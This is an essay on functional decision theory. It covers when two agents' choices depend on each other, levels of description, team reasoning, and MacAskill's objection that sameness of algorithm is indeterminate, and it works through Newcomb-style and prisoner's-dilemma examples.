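Players can also share a reason for their choices without sharing a history. The writer Douglas Hofstadter, whose work Oesterheld builds on, compares rational choice to division. Schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing an answer, and those who do it correctly all get 39. If there is one rational answer to the dilemma, players who reason well will agree on it wherever they learned to reason. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar algorithms, partly because players rarely have anyone to tell them that they are all rational.

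A common origin is not enough by itself to make one choice depend on another. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's example of an imaginary gene that makes people want to chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk of death, even though gum chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene. Someone who knows this should chew gum, since refusing would not remove the gene.

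Oesterheld distinguishes players with similar algorithms from the gene case because the connection between the players is logical and does not come from a common cause. But MacDermott and colleagues' physical graph does contain a common cause of the twins' choices, their source code. If an agent changes only her own rule in that graph, her twin's choice stays the same, just as the gene does when someone refuses gum. The contrast with the gene therefore does not justify setting the shared variable, because it relies on a graph in which the agent already sets that variable. It does identify a relevant difference, which is that the twin, unlike an abscess, weighs considerations, and they are the same ones the agent weighs.

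Oesterheld imagines near-copies who have forgotten different childhood memories or who read the rules in different fonts. Their choices will stay strongly correlated as long as these differences do not affect their reasoning. In large groups, even a weak correlation can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Cooperating in the postal game costs a player $5, and each additional cooperator among the other 19 players gives her $2. Cooperation is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, which means raising each other player's probability of cooperating by about 13 percentage points on average.

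Oesterheld doubts there is a simple general rule for working out these correlations. He compares the task to finding the principle behind an act, as Immanuel Kant's ethics requires. But he expects that correlations, unlike Kantian principles, have a correct answer once we have a full theory of how to learn and decide.

### Noise, random choices and time limits

Differences that a high-level model leaves out can still change what a player does. Suppose Ann and Mia each follow the shared output 90% of the time and independently do the opposite 10% of the time. Before deliberating, Ann thinks the shared output is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect". Her expected payoffs then depend on how she evaluates her options.

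| How Ann evaluates an option | Cooperate | Defect | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sets the shared output | 2.89 | 1.29 | Cooperate |
| She treats her own act as evidence | 2.46 | 1.72 | Cooperate |
| She sets her own act | 1.50 | 3.00 | Defect |

If Ann sets the shared output to "cooperate", both players cooperate 81% of the time, Ann alone defects 9% of the time, and both defect 1% of the time. Her expected payoff is 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89. This noise weakens the dependence without removing it, as Yudkowsky and Soares say of imperfect predictors. Cooperation remains better for any error rate below 50%. If Ann instead treats her act as evidence, cooperation remains better only up to an error rate of about 17%. If she sets a variable that comes after the noise, Mia's choice does not change, and Ann should defect however small the error rate is.

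Sylvester Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2022) that real followers of FDT are in this last position. Nobody can carry out the ideal theory exactly, so each agent approximates it with her own shortcuts. Kollin represents the two approximations as separate variables, each with an arrow from the ideal theory. An agent who sets the output of her own approximation doesn't change the output of the other agent's approximation, so she defects. If she instead treats her choice as evidence of what the other agent will do, she can still cooperate, provided the approximations are similar enough.

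Kollin considers the objection that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly on simple problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. He replies that they would have to agree on exactly which problems to include, because even one difference would make their functions distinct. This requirement seems too strict. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent sets her function's output for the problem in front of her, so she and the other agent need not agree about every other problem. But agreement on a single problem can be accidental, so she would still need to check that the other agent has the same reasons.

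Another possible repair is for each agent to suppose a change in the ideal theory itself, since both approximations depend on it. Both agents would then cooperate. Kollin finds this plausible but is unsure whether it is sound, because the agents may only be pretending to affect each other.

Two players who make exactly the same decision can still act differently if that decision is to randomize. If the shared output is "toss a coin" and the players use separate coins, each of the four outcomes is equally likely and Ann expects 2.25, less than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation. She might try to escape the dependence by using randomness to act differently from Mia and then defecting. In a comment below *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky objects that the decision to add noise is itself a product of the shared reasoning, so others who reason the same way will try the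 same trick.

A time limit can break the agreement more systematically. Suppose each payoff is the sum of a long list of prizes, and a player who runs out of time defects automatically. Ann finishes and finds that mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff, but Mia is slower and always runs out of time, so she defects. The original high-level model still fits both players in short games but fails for Mia in long ones. Kollin notes that a faster agent could try to match a slower one's approximation, but would have to give up some accuracy.

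Ann can repair the model by adding a variable for whether each player finishes in time. The repaired model also fits both players in long games, but it implies a different choice for Ann. Changing the result of the comparison no longer changes what Mia does in a long game, because Mia defects before she reaches a result. Ann would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she should defect.

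## Whether an agent may choose the level it identifies with

Ann changed her model of the game because she learned that Mia might run out of time. It would be more troubling if she could change the model whenever a different one suited her, because a coarse description of her decision process can give her a reason to cooperate while a fine one can give her a reason to defect.

"Choosing a level" can mean several things:

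- Ann can pick a description of her decision process. Whether she calls it "subtracting one payoff from another" or "checking which payoff is larger", her brain does the same thing.
- She can decide what to call "I". She might mean her whole self, with her memories and moods, or only the part of her that compares payoffs.
- She can change the process itself, so that fewer personal details affect her choice.

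Ann can change what other people do or what they can predict only by changing her decision process. Suppose she cooperates when mutual cooperation has the higher payoff, except on the 30% of days when she is in a bad mood and defects. Someone who knows the payoffs but not her mood does best to predict cooperation every time, and will be right on 70% of days. If Ann learns to ignore her mood, the same prediction is right every day. A player who cooperates only when at least 90% sure that Ann will too now has a reason to cooperate. Leaving her moods out of the description would not have had this effect, because Ann would still have defected on bad days.

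The timing of the change also matters. Suppose a predictor studies Ann on Monday, and on Tuesday she learns to ignore her mood. This does not physically alter Monday's prediction, so an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would change herself only for the sake of later predictions. But a good predictor might have foreseen on Monday that Ann would change. Under functional decision theory (FDT), Monday's prediction can then depend on the reasoning that led her to change.

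### The whole person and the decision algorithm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines two copies of a deterministic program in separate rooms with identical inputs. Each copy can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. As in the earlier dilemma against a copy, both must act alike, and Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the $1,000. But he also finds the case very strange, because each copy seems able to write on a whiteboard in the other's room, even from light-years away. If one copy draws a kitten eating a windmill on its own whiteboard, so does the other.

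Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, replied that the strangeness comes from using "you" for a single body. He argues that if two identical copies are in identical rooms, there is no further fact about which one is you. "You" refers to both copies until they observe different things. Both bodies draw the kitten because you are in two places, and neither body controls the other.

Hardly anyone has an exact copy, so Soares distinguishes a whole person from her decision algorithm, the much smaller part of her that decides what to do in a simple problem. Only a copy of the whole person would draw the same picture she does, but something that shared just her decision algorithm would still make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, which Soares thinks is enough for cooperation. Similarly, he imagines a predictor who has no idea what someone will draw but can easily tell whether she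 will take one box in Newcomb's problem.

Soares therefore denies that he, as a whole person, controls the past when he takes one box. Suppose someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, then bets on the answer. Later, Soares uses another calculator to check whether 1331 is prime, which includes checking whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused the bet. Soares compares himself to that longer calculation, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined a short calculation that is only one part of what he computes.

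Carlsmith expected the case to keep feeling magical because he identifies with his full self. If a "squid-person" ten light-years away ran his decision algorithm, he would feel as if he were controlling something else very far away.

Soares answered with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. If he and Carlsmith sat across a room and recognized that they were in a stag hunt, they would do the same short calculation and reach the same conclusion. That calculation would determine what both did, but neither man would control the other. Soares suggests checking this with a choice that depends on more of each person. If each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, both might aim for something obvious, but the pictures would not match.

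Carlsmith could imagine feeling some control over a good predictor who would hunt stag if he hunted stag and hare if he hunted hare. But he thought he and Soares would soon be debating the best way to talk, and he was not very attached to his own way. Soares also allowed that the disagreement might come down to how they defined "you", though he thought his definition was better. He agreed that people control a predictor who looks at them and copies their answer, but he thought it was misleading to describe this in terms of the whole person when the predictor needs to look at only a small part of that person.

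This part of the dispute does seem verbal. FDT's formula has a variable for the output of the agent's decision function, but none for what the agent calls "I". If the squid-person computes that function, an agent who follows FDT should cooperate with it, whether she thinks of it as herself or as a stranger. She can't remove the arrow from the function's output to the squid-person's act by deciding that she is really her whole self.

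But calling a copy "I" may have other effects if it leads an agent to care about the copy's payoff. One reader of the exchange accepted that an identical copy would be him for decision theory purposes, but would still object to being killed and replaced by it. FDT is compatible with his view. In the original dilemma, the agent cooperates with her copy because she would rather get 3 than 1, even if she is indifferent to what the copy gets.

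A more substantial question is what belongs to the decision algorithm. Another reader asked about an alien whose decision process is known to be completely different from Ann's but has a 90% chance of producing the same choice. If Ann treats her own act as evidence, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. One reply was that Ann needs to know only how the alien would behave if she cooperated or if she defected, not how its algorithm works. The first reader objected that this is not the dependence FDT's founders described, since the two algorithms are merely correlated. I think the objection is right, because the 90% figure, like a list of Ben's past choices, does not show that one choice would have changed with the other.

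### Keeping personal details out of a decision

Soares thinks people have some control over how much of themselves goes into a decision. When someone decides what to draw, she can let the wind on her face or her latest train of thought affect her choice. When she faces a dilemma, she can reduce it to a simple, abstract problem and ignore everything else. Simplifying the problem this way changes the process that produces her choice, so it can make her more predictable and give her more in common with other players.

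Soares says that people can choose only what their own decision algorithms select. If people think they have overruled their algorithm, he says, they have misidentified the part of themselves that makes decisions. When Carlsmith asked whether Soares controls the output of his algorithm, Soares answered that the algorithm controls what *he* does. He cannot make taking both boxes the better option or make his decision theory recommend the worse one.

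Soares makes an exception for people who have not settled on a decision theory. Someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem may be influenced by her personality and by arguments she has just heard. Much more of her is involved in the decision, so she and her algorithm are nearly the same thing. Soares says this is no longer true of him, because he has already thought it through.

So how much of a person belongs to her decision algorithm is partly a fact about her, which can change and which an experimenter could test. If changing Ann's mood or the last argument she heard would change her choice, a model that omits these details does not fit her decision process. She cannot make the model fit better just by saying that she identifies with her comparison of payoffs.

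Abstracting a problem may not remove as much personal detail as Soares suggests. Ann might think of the dilemma as "a symmetric game" while Mia thinks of it as "a game against a stranger". They could then apply the same method to different abstract problems and make different choices. Their personal histories would have affected how they simplified the problem, even if nothing personal entered the calculation afterwards.

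### A procedure built from what the agents know of each other

In the discussion of Soares's notes, Vladimir Nesov thinks that separating a whole person from her decision algorithm doesn't settle which facts are built into the algorithm and which it receives as input. For example, Ann's algorithm could include the fact that she is Ann, or it could produce a rule for whoever is playing. Other players won't share an algorithm with too many facts built in, but with too few it may have to consider so many possible situations that it runs out of time or memory. A workable level lies in between, and it differs from one group of agents to another.

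Nesov therefore starts from the group of agents and proposes building a shared procedure, which he calls an adjudicator, from their common knowledge of each other. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The agents allow the adjudicator some influence over what they do. If the extent of that influence is also common knowledge, the adjudicator can take it into account.

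Suppose it is common knowledge between Ann and Mia that each compares R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, with P, the payoff from mutual defection. Their adjudicator could be the procedure "cooperate if R is larger", which does not depend on how either of them makes the comparison. They could understand this procedure completely while knowing little about each other, or even about themselves. Because the procedure belongs to neither of them individually, Ann does not have to find a copy of her own algorithm in Mia.

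A person has much more in common with her later self. One reader of Carlsmith's essay works out his passwords from the names of websites, using a rule that is sometimes ambiguous. When he isn't sure which version of a name to use, he picks whichever he feels like, and months later he nearly always picks the same one. Letting his whims affect the choice helps him here. A rule that removed all personal detail would be better for coordinating with Mia, but it would also remove the whims that lead him back to the same password.

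Nesov's proposal explains why one level would not suit every case. It also makes the level less a matter of any one agent's preference, since Ann can't create common knowledge just by wanting it. But the adjudicator is useful only if the agents follow it, and each could gain by ignoring it while the other obeys. Nesov answers that agents should commit to following such a procedure before they know what it will recommend, and not reconsider when the recommendation arrives. This works if the commitment is itself common knowledge. If Ann and Mia have never communicated, each may have to guess whether the other has committed.

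### The regress of levels

Adopting a level can affect the choice that follows, so choosing a level can become a game of its own. In this constructed example, a player who adopts the coarse level treats the comparison of payoffs as shared and cooperates, while a player who adopts the fine level treats her steps as hers alone and defects. Neither player can see which level the other has adopted. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

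| | Mia adopts the coarse level | Mia adopts the fine level |
|---|---|---|
| Ann adopts the coarse level | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann adopts the fine level | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the original dilemma, so the same two calculations apply. If Ann holds Mia's level fixed, she should adopt the fine level, but if she supposes that Mia will adopt the same level as her, she should adopt the coarse one.

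To decide which calculation to use, Ann has to know whether her process for picking a level counts as the same as Mia's. That depends on the level at which she describes those two processes. If she tries to choose that level by its payoffs too, she faces the same table again, no matter how many times she repeats the step.

Elisabeth Pacherie's *Framing Joint Action* (2011) finds the same structure in the choice between asking "What should I do?" and asking "What should we do?" Players who ask which question *I* should ask will arrive at "What should I do?", while those who ask which question *we* should ask will arrive at "What should we do?" Pacherie concludes that, under the usual assumptions of game theory, players cannot rationally choose between the two questions. Petersson's *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (2016) quotes her argument in support of a similar conclusion.

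The table changes if the players can see each other's level before they act. A player at the coarse level could then cooperate with others at that level and defect against everyone else. If Mia adopts the coarse level with probability q, adopting it would be worth 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, to Ann, while adopting the fine level would be worth 1. Ann would have a reason to adopt the coarse level even if she held Mia's level fixed. But Mia can't see a description that Ann has privately settled on, so Ann would have to change her decision process and let Mia see the result.

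When the levels are hidden, facts about how Ann and Mia reach their decisions may still stop the regress. Ann could keep asking for reasons forever, but in practice she will act at some point, and a process she did not choose will have determined which questions she asked before then. If she and Mia were exact copies in the same situation, they would make the same choice at every stage, including the choice of a level, so Ann would compare 3 with 1 every time.

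If the players are not copies, their reasoning may match only up to some stage. Suppose Ann picks her level after reading about decision theory, while Mia has never heard of levels and acts on her comparison of the payoffs. They share the comparison but not the step in which Ann decides whether to act on it. If Ann adopts the fine level and defects, Mia still cooperates and Ann gets 5. Soares could say that Ann's algorithm included this extra step all along, so she was wrong to identify it with the comparison alone.

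Ann has therefore made herself less like Mia just by asking which level to adopt. If she had acted on the comparison without questioning it, as Mia does, the coarse model would have fitted both of them. If Mia had read the same books and reasoned about levels in the same way, their processes would match again, because both would include the extra step. Ann can be wrong about which of these situations she is in, and she can't find out by adopting a level.

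Facts about the match between two processes stop the regress only for an agent who already accepts that she should suppose a change in whatever the processes share. An agent who follows CDT would instead hold even an exact copy's choice of level fixed and adopt the fine level. The facts must also be about the processes themselves, and critics of FDT may doubt that they are if any match depends on how someone describes the processes.

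### Frames that nobody chooses

Pacherie's argument concerns team reasoning, a theory of how people cooperate. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks what "we" should do, works out the best combination of actions for the group, and does her part in it. Gold's *Team Reasoning* illustrates the theory with a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. High seems the obvious choice, and Gold cites an experiment in which 54 of 56 people chose it. But standard game theory recommends high only to a player who expects the other to choose it, and the same is true of low. A player who asks what "we" should do can choose high because it is her part in the best combination.

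Asking this question is different from caring about the group. Petersson uses the economist Michael Bacharach's term "team benefactor" for someone who wants the best for her group but still asks what *she* should do. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a player gets 3.5 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and each gets 2 instead of 1 if both defect. A team benefactor who cares about the average payoff should cooperate if she expects the other player to, since the average is then 3 rather than 1.75. If she expects him to defect, she should defect too, since the average is then 2 rather than 1.75. A team reasoner compares all the combinations of choices at once and cooperates, because mutual cooperation has the highest average.

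In Bacharach's theory, a player's frame is the set of concepts she uses to think about her situation, and she does not choose whether it includes "we". The concept may come to mind because she notices that both players would do better by cooperating, but it may not if she is struck by the thought that the other player could double-cross her. Once she identifies with the group, she reasons as a member of it.

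Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, sets out what follows if the "we" frame comes to each player independently with probability ω. Players who have the frame cooperate, and the others defect. The expected payoff for the group is

ω²C + 2ω(1 − ω)F + (1 − ω)²D,

where C is the group's payoff if both cooperate, F its payoff if only one does, and D its payoff if both defect. If the group's payoff is the average, then in the modified game C is 3, F is 1.75 and D is 2. Cooperating is better for the group than defecting when ω is more than one third. In the original dilemma, F is 2.5 and D is 1, so a team reasoner should cooperate however small ω is, because even one cooperator raises the average.

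A team reasoner can therefore cooperate without believing that the other player's choice depends on hers. She may end up with 0 if he never thought of the two of them as "we". Robert Sugden, who developed the other main version of the theory, thinks nobody should have to take this risk. In his version, a player acts on team reasoning only if she has reason to believe that the others will too. An agent who follows FDT instead needs to know whether the other player shares her decision function, which he might do without ever thinking of the two of them as "us".

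Bacharach avoids the regress by assuming that players do not choose their frame. Players who think in terms of "we" can work out what is rational for the group, and those who think in terms of "I" can do the same for themselves, but they do not adopt either frame by weighing payoffs. *We-thinking and vacillation between frames* (2012), intended to complete Bacharach's theory, adds a model of players who move back and forth between the two frames.

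Sugden treats team reasoning as something a player decides to endorse. But, as Gold explains, Sugden agrees with Bacharach that the player can't choose it as a means to her goals, because every goal belongs to some agent. Until she settles whether that agent is herself or the group, she has no goals by which to judge the choice. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that a person should act as part of whatever unit best achieves her goals. Gold finds this problematic because it seems to give the individual's goals priority over the group's, and it is unclear why.

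The philosopher Raimo Tuomela also held that people can sometimes rationally choose to think as a group. Petersson suspects that Tuomela confused two kinds of change. We can decide to regard a beehive as one thing or as thousands of bees, depending on what is useful. But we can't decide in the same way to stop fearing something and start hoping for it, and Petersson thinks a shift from "I" to "we" is more like this. Ann's decision process, like the beehive, stays the same when she picks a new description of it, whereas a shift from "I" to "we" changes how she reaches her decision.

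Gold also applies team reasoning within a single life. Someone deciding whether to eat dessert tonight may see herself as a separate agent who enjoys the dessert and leaves the bad effects to later selves. Or she may see herself as one member of a team that includes those later selves, which gives her a reason to stick to an earlier plan. Unlike the reluctant gym-goer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, she can have this reason without expecting her later decisions to match tonight's.

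Bacharach's theory is better at explaining why some people cooperate than at telling Ann what to do when both frames have occurred to her. FDT is meant to give advice, so its defenders have to explain why the level Ann uses is the right one for predicting what would follow from each choice, not just report which level agents use.

People also have some indirect control over their frames. Petersson allows that we can encourage people to think as a group by changing the conditions that lead them to identify with one. Ann might spend time with Mia before the game, until it feels natural to think of the two of them as "us". If only Ann's frame changes, she gets 3 instead of 5 when Mia cooperates, and 0 instead of 1 when Mia defects. If Mia's frame changes too, both cooperate and get 3 each, instead of the 1 each they would have got by defecting as strangers.

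## The objection that the choice of level makes dependence arbitrary

If two decision processes match only under a particular description, the dependence between them may be a product of that description. William MacAskill presses this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. The advice of functional decision theory (FDT) depends on which other processes run the agent's algorithm.
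2. No objective fact settles whether two processes run the same algorithm.
3. Therefore, no objective fact settles what FDT advises.

FDT's defenders can hardly reject the first premise. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent controls the algorithm that her twin implements "because those are the same algorithm". If the algorithms differ, the twin's choice may be only correlated with hers, and FDT ignores mere correlations. MacAskill adds that weakening "same" to "similar" would not help, because he believes judgements of similarity face the same problem. So the argument rests mainly on the second premise, which he supports with an example about two calculators.

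### The calculator with the extra minus sign

One calculator is ordinary. The other is foreign and prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into both, the ordinary one shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reports the negative of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, both machines simply add and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is running. He says the same of a predictor's simulation of an agent in Newcomb's problem. She should take one box if the simulation's symbols are read so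 that it runs her algorithm, and both boxes if they are read so that it does not.

A defender of pragmatic FDT, the variant discussed in earlier sections, replied in July 2026 that nobody needs to know what the foreign sign means. The two calculators compute the same function up to relabelling. Let f be the function one system computes and g the function the other computes. They are the same up to relabelling if there is a one-to-one renaming α of the inputs and a one-to-one renaming β of the outputs such that

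g(α(x)) = β(f(x))

for every input x. For the calculators, α leaves every sum as it is, and β adds a minus sign where there is none and removes it where there is one. Anyone who supposes that our calculator shows 7337 should suppose that the foreign one shows −7337, whatever its makers meant by the sign.

A constructed version of Newcomb's problem supports this reply. Suppose a predictor runs a perfect simulation of the agent, but it prints "both" when the agent would take one box and "one" when the agent would take both. If the predictor knows about the reversal, she fills the opaque box when she reads "both". An agent who takes one box then gets $1,000,000 and an agent who takes both gets $1,000, so FDT recommends one box. If the predictor takes the printout literally, she fills the box when she reads "one". Taking one box then yields nothing and taking both yields $1,001,000, so FDT recommends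 both. The advice differs because the two predictors respond differently to the same printout, which is an observable fact and doesn't depend on what the printed word "really" means.

The calculators are a weak example of indeterminate advice, because two interpretations can differ on whether the algorithms are the same and still imply the same thing about what would happen if one output were different. But this reply works only if we already know which renaming to use.

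### How much a renaming can do

In a hypothetical example, Ann applies the definition to a single prisoner's dilemma against Ben, who follows his stored rule and cooperates. Each can output only "cooperate" or "defect", so there are two ways to pair her outputs with his.

| Pairing of outputs | If Ann cooperates | If Ann defects | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: her "cooperate" goes with his "cooperate" | Ben cooperates and she gets 3 | Ben defects and she gets 1 | Cooperate |
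| Crossed: her "cooperate" goes with his "defect" | Ben defects and she gets 0 | Ben cooperates and she gets 5 | Defect |

Under the crossed pairing, Ann "controls" Ben into doing the opposite of what she does. This is absurd, but the result of the game would not expose it, because trusting either pairing leads Ann to act in a way that makes it come true. If she trusts the straight pairing, she cooperates and so does Ben, as that pairing predicts. If she trusts the crossed pairing, she defects while Ben cooperates, which fits the crossed pairing. On one problem with two possible answers, any two functions are the same up to relabelling, so the definition doesn't rule anything out.

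Requiring two decision functions to match under a renaming rules out more when there are more problems and the same renaming must apply to all of them. Suppose an agent's decision function is her list of answers to ten yes-or-no problems. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, and the number that count as the same as hers depends on which renamings we allow.

| Renaming allowed | Lists that match a given list |
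|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Swapping "yes" and "no" on all ten problems at once | 2 |
| Reordering the problems, with no swap | 1 to 252 |
| Reordering the problems, with or without the swap | 2 to 420 |
| Swapping "yes" and "no" separately on each problem | 1,024 |

Reordering lets Ann's answer to the first problem correspond to Ben's answer to the seventh, so only the number of yeses matters. A list with five yeses matches the 252 lists that have five. If we also allow the swap, a list with four yeses matches the 210 lists with four and the 210 with six. Two people who answered the ten problems by tossing coins would have about a 0.2% chance of matching if we allow only the swap, and about 29% if we also allow reordering.

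The definition permits the last row, though it may seem like cheating, if we list the outputs finely enough. If each of the ten problems has its own pair of answers, such as "one box" and "both boxes" for Newcomb's problem and "cooperate" and "defect" for the dilemma, there are twenty outputs instead of two. A one-to-one renaming can then swap the two answers to any one problem without changing the rest, so every list matches every other. The theorem that any algorithm fits a network under some unlimited recoding is a more elaborate case of the same difficulty.

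The objection is stronger when the renaming is less restricted. If any renaming is allowed, Ann can find a match with anyone, but accidental matches are rare when the same renaming must hold across many problems.

It also matters whether someone can justify the renaming without first looking at the answers. An engineer could open the foreign calculator, find the part that reverses the sign, and know that the same renaming will work for every sum. In an online discussion of FDT in 2026, one reader described a similar case with two players, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. Their programs are identical except that one is written in a language where capital and small letters have exchanged meanings. The first player supposes that her program cooperates in her room. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record of its steps, the result is still a correct record, so the program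 also cooperates in the blue room. Translating the program into the other language doesn't change its behaviour. She can therefore conclude, before she knows what she will do, that if she cooperates, the other player does too.

Ann cannot give such an argument for the crossed pairing. To support it, she would have to find something in Ben's decision process that reverses her conclusion. If Ben worked through her reasoning and then did the opposite, the crossed pairing would be correct, and she would be right to defect and expect 5.

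MacAskill anticipates that FDT's defenders might find a precise account of when two processes run the same algorithm. He worries that under nearly all such accounts, too many processes would count as running the same one. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too, even though the economy has nothing to do with how many boxes she should take.

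Pragmatic FDT avoids this by using only matches that the agent can find, check and gain from, and nobody has proposed a plausible one between a brain and the economy. Requiring the internal steps to match would also rule out most coincidences. One reader in the 2026 discussion thought that the economy would have to contain something like a full simulation of a human brain, and accepted that a person would then have some influence over it. Someone answered that even if part of the economy corresponded to his choice to defect, defecting would not seem to affect it. This disagreement is about FDT itself. A stricter account of matching can make the awkward case very unlikely, but a person who thinks that a match never gives anyone influence would still object.

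### A predictor that grows more sophisticated

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice, besides being indeterminate, can change too suddenly. Suppose a brain lesion makes people more likely to take one box and also, by some physical route, leads to money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision function. Now suppose the lesion leads to the money through another person, who sees that it will make the agent take only one box and fills the opaque box for that reason. MacAskill presumes that followers of FDT will want to take one box, since somebody is now predicting them. But this person might understand only part of what she is doing, or almost none of it, so the advice switches somewhere between a mere physical route and a proper predictor.

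One reply is that a person who only checks for a lesion, like the predictor who goes by eye colour, is not computing the agent's decision function, so FDT can still recommend taking both boxes. But MacAskill has a second series of cases in which the lesion itself gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor. He finds it very implausible that one tiny physical change in this series could determine how many boxes someone should take.

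Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, was puzzled by this complaint because every decision theory has such switches. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another has 1, a slight increase in the first can reverse the recommendation. The recommendation of causal decision theory (CDT) can also switch when a small change in probability makes one causal structure more important than another.

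These comparisons leave out how much is at stake at the switch. When two expected values cross, the options are almost equally good, so a small mistake makes little difference. FDT's switch is different if sameness of algorithm is all or nothing. With the figures used earlier for Newcomb's problem, taking one box is $1,000 worse than taking both if the prediction does not depend on the agent's function, and $979,000 better if it does. A tiny change in the lesion would move the difference directly from one figure to the other.

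The agent can smooth out the jump by hedging, as Ann might against Ben. If she gives the dependence a weight d between 0 and 1, the advantage of taking one box is

979,000d − 1,000(1 − d),

which rises gradually with d and passes zero when d is about 0.001. The advice still switches there, but the two options are worth nearly the same on either side. But if she already knows every physical detail of the lesion, d has to measure something other than ordinary uncertainty, such as how closely the lesion resembles her decision process. She then needs a way to measure resemblance, and that depends on a level of description.

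A comment on MacAskill's essay gives an example in which partial dependence seems natural. MacAskill imagined a predictor who bases predictions on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Suppose the agent is a Scot who takes both boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she imagines taking one box instead, she might suppose that those 10% would too. That change may be too small to alter what the predictor expects of Scots, so her choice is connected to the prediction, but only weakly.

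Pragmatic FDT's defender goes further than Demski and says that the advice should switch more than once:

- Against a predictor who goes only by nationality, the agent should take both boxes, because her choice does not affect her nationality.
- Against a perceptive person with a good feel for character, there is some connection, but usually too little to make use of, so she should usually take both.
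- Against a predictor who runs a full simulation, she should take one.
- If she is clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she should take one box there and both boxes in reality.

On this view, each switch follows a change in what the agent's decision could make a difference to. This explains the first and last cases well, since a physical description of the predictor and the agent seems to be enough there. The case of the perceptive person is harder, because her impression of the agent's character may reflect how the agent reasons or only how people with that sort of face tend to behave. Most impressions probably reflect some of each.

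### The dispute of June and July 2026

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which repeats the calculator example and adds new problems. FDT needs a rule for how a change in one algorithm would affect a different but similar one. The rule should not depend on irrelevant likenesses, such as whether two people make similar jokes. It also should not depend only on how well their choices correlate, because FDT would then treat a gene that correlates with taking both boxes like a predictor.

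Counting only correlations with other algorithms does not solve this problem. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a lesion that is harmless in itself, and an algorithm that checks who has it, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking then correlates with an algorithm's output, but refusing to smoke would still not improve anyone's health. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that there is no uniquely correct way to measure how similar two algorithms are, beyond how well their outputs correlate.

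The tests described in earlier sections show that this conclusion is partly right. An interchange intervention does not measure how often two people make the same choice, and their jokes would not change its result unless the jokes affected their decisions. So there are measures of the kind Bentham's Bulldog doubts anyone could supply. But someone has to choose a high-level model before running the test, and no model is uniquely correct.

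Some readers answered that the problem cannot be hopeless, because people can prove that different sorting programs always give the same result. Another reader pointed out that no general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. This limits what an agent can find out, but it does not show that there is no fact to find. The same reader raised the more serious difficulty that FDT also has to deal with algorithms that give different outputs on some problems. A proof that two programs always agree does not show how a change in one program would affect another that only sometimes agrees with it.

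Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox. Someone who has been psychologically identical to Ann until now defects against her in a prisoner's dilemma. If his defection is fixed, Ann should defect too and get 1 instead of 0. But then they have made the same choice and seem to run the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives her 3 and mutual defection gives her 1. If she cooperates, though, they have made different choices and run different algorithms, so she should defect. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the puzzle is about which act Ann has most reason to take given all the facts, not about how she reacts to his choice, which she may not know.

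The loop arises because the paradox uses Ann's present choice to decide whether the two algorithms are the same. Only the coarser levels described earlier allow this. Suppose sameness depends instead on the processes that lead up to the choice. If both processes are deterministic and exactly alike, her duplicate's defection means that Ann will defect too. FDT would have recommended cooperation to both of them, so his defection shows that neither is following its advice. If chance enters the two processes separately, they can have the same history and still produce different choices. Ann should then treat the random part of his choice as fixed. Her choice does not change whether the algorithms were the same in either case. The paradox is a good reason not to define sameness by the present choice, but it does not show that every other definition fails.

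Two defences of FDT followed in July. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) argues that FDT gives better results than its rivals in fair problems, but leaves to specialists the question of whether the theory is well defined. It treats the agent and the simulation in Newcomb's problem as two instances of FDT with the same input, so they must give the same output. MacAskill says that whether two processes run the same algorithm depends on interpretation, although few people would dispute that they do when one is a perfect simulation of the other.

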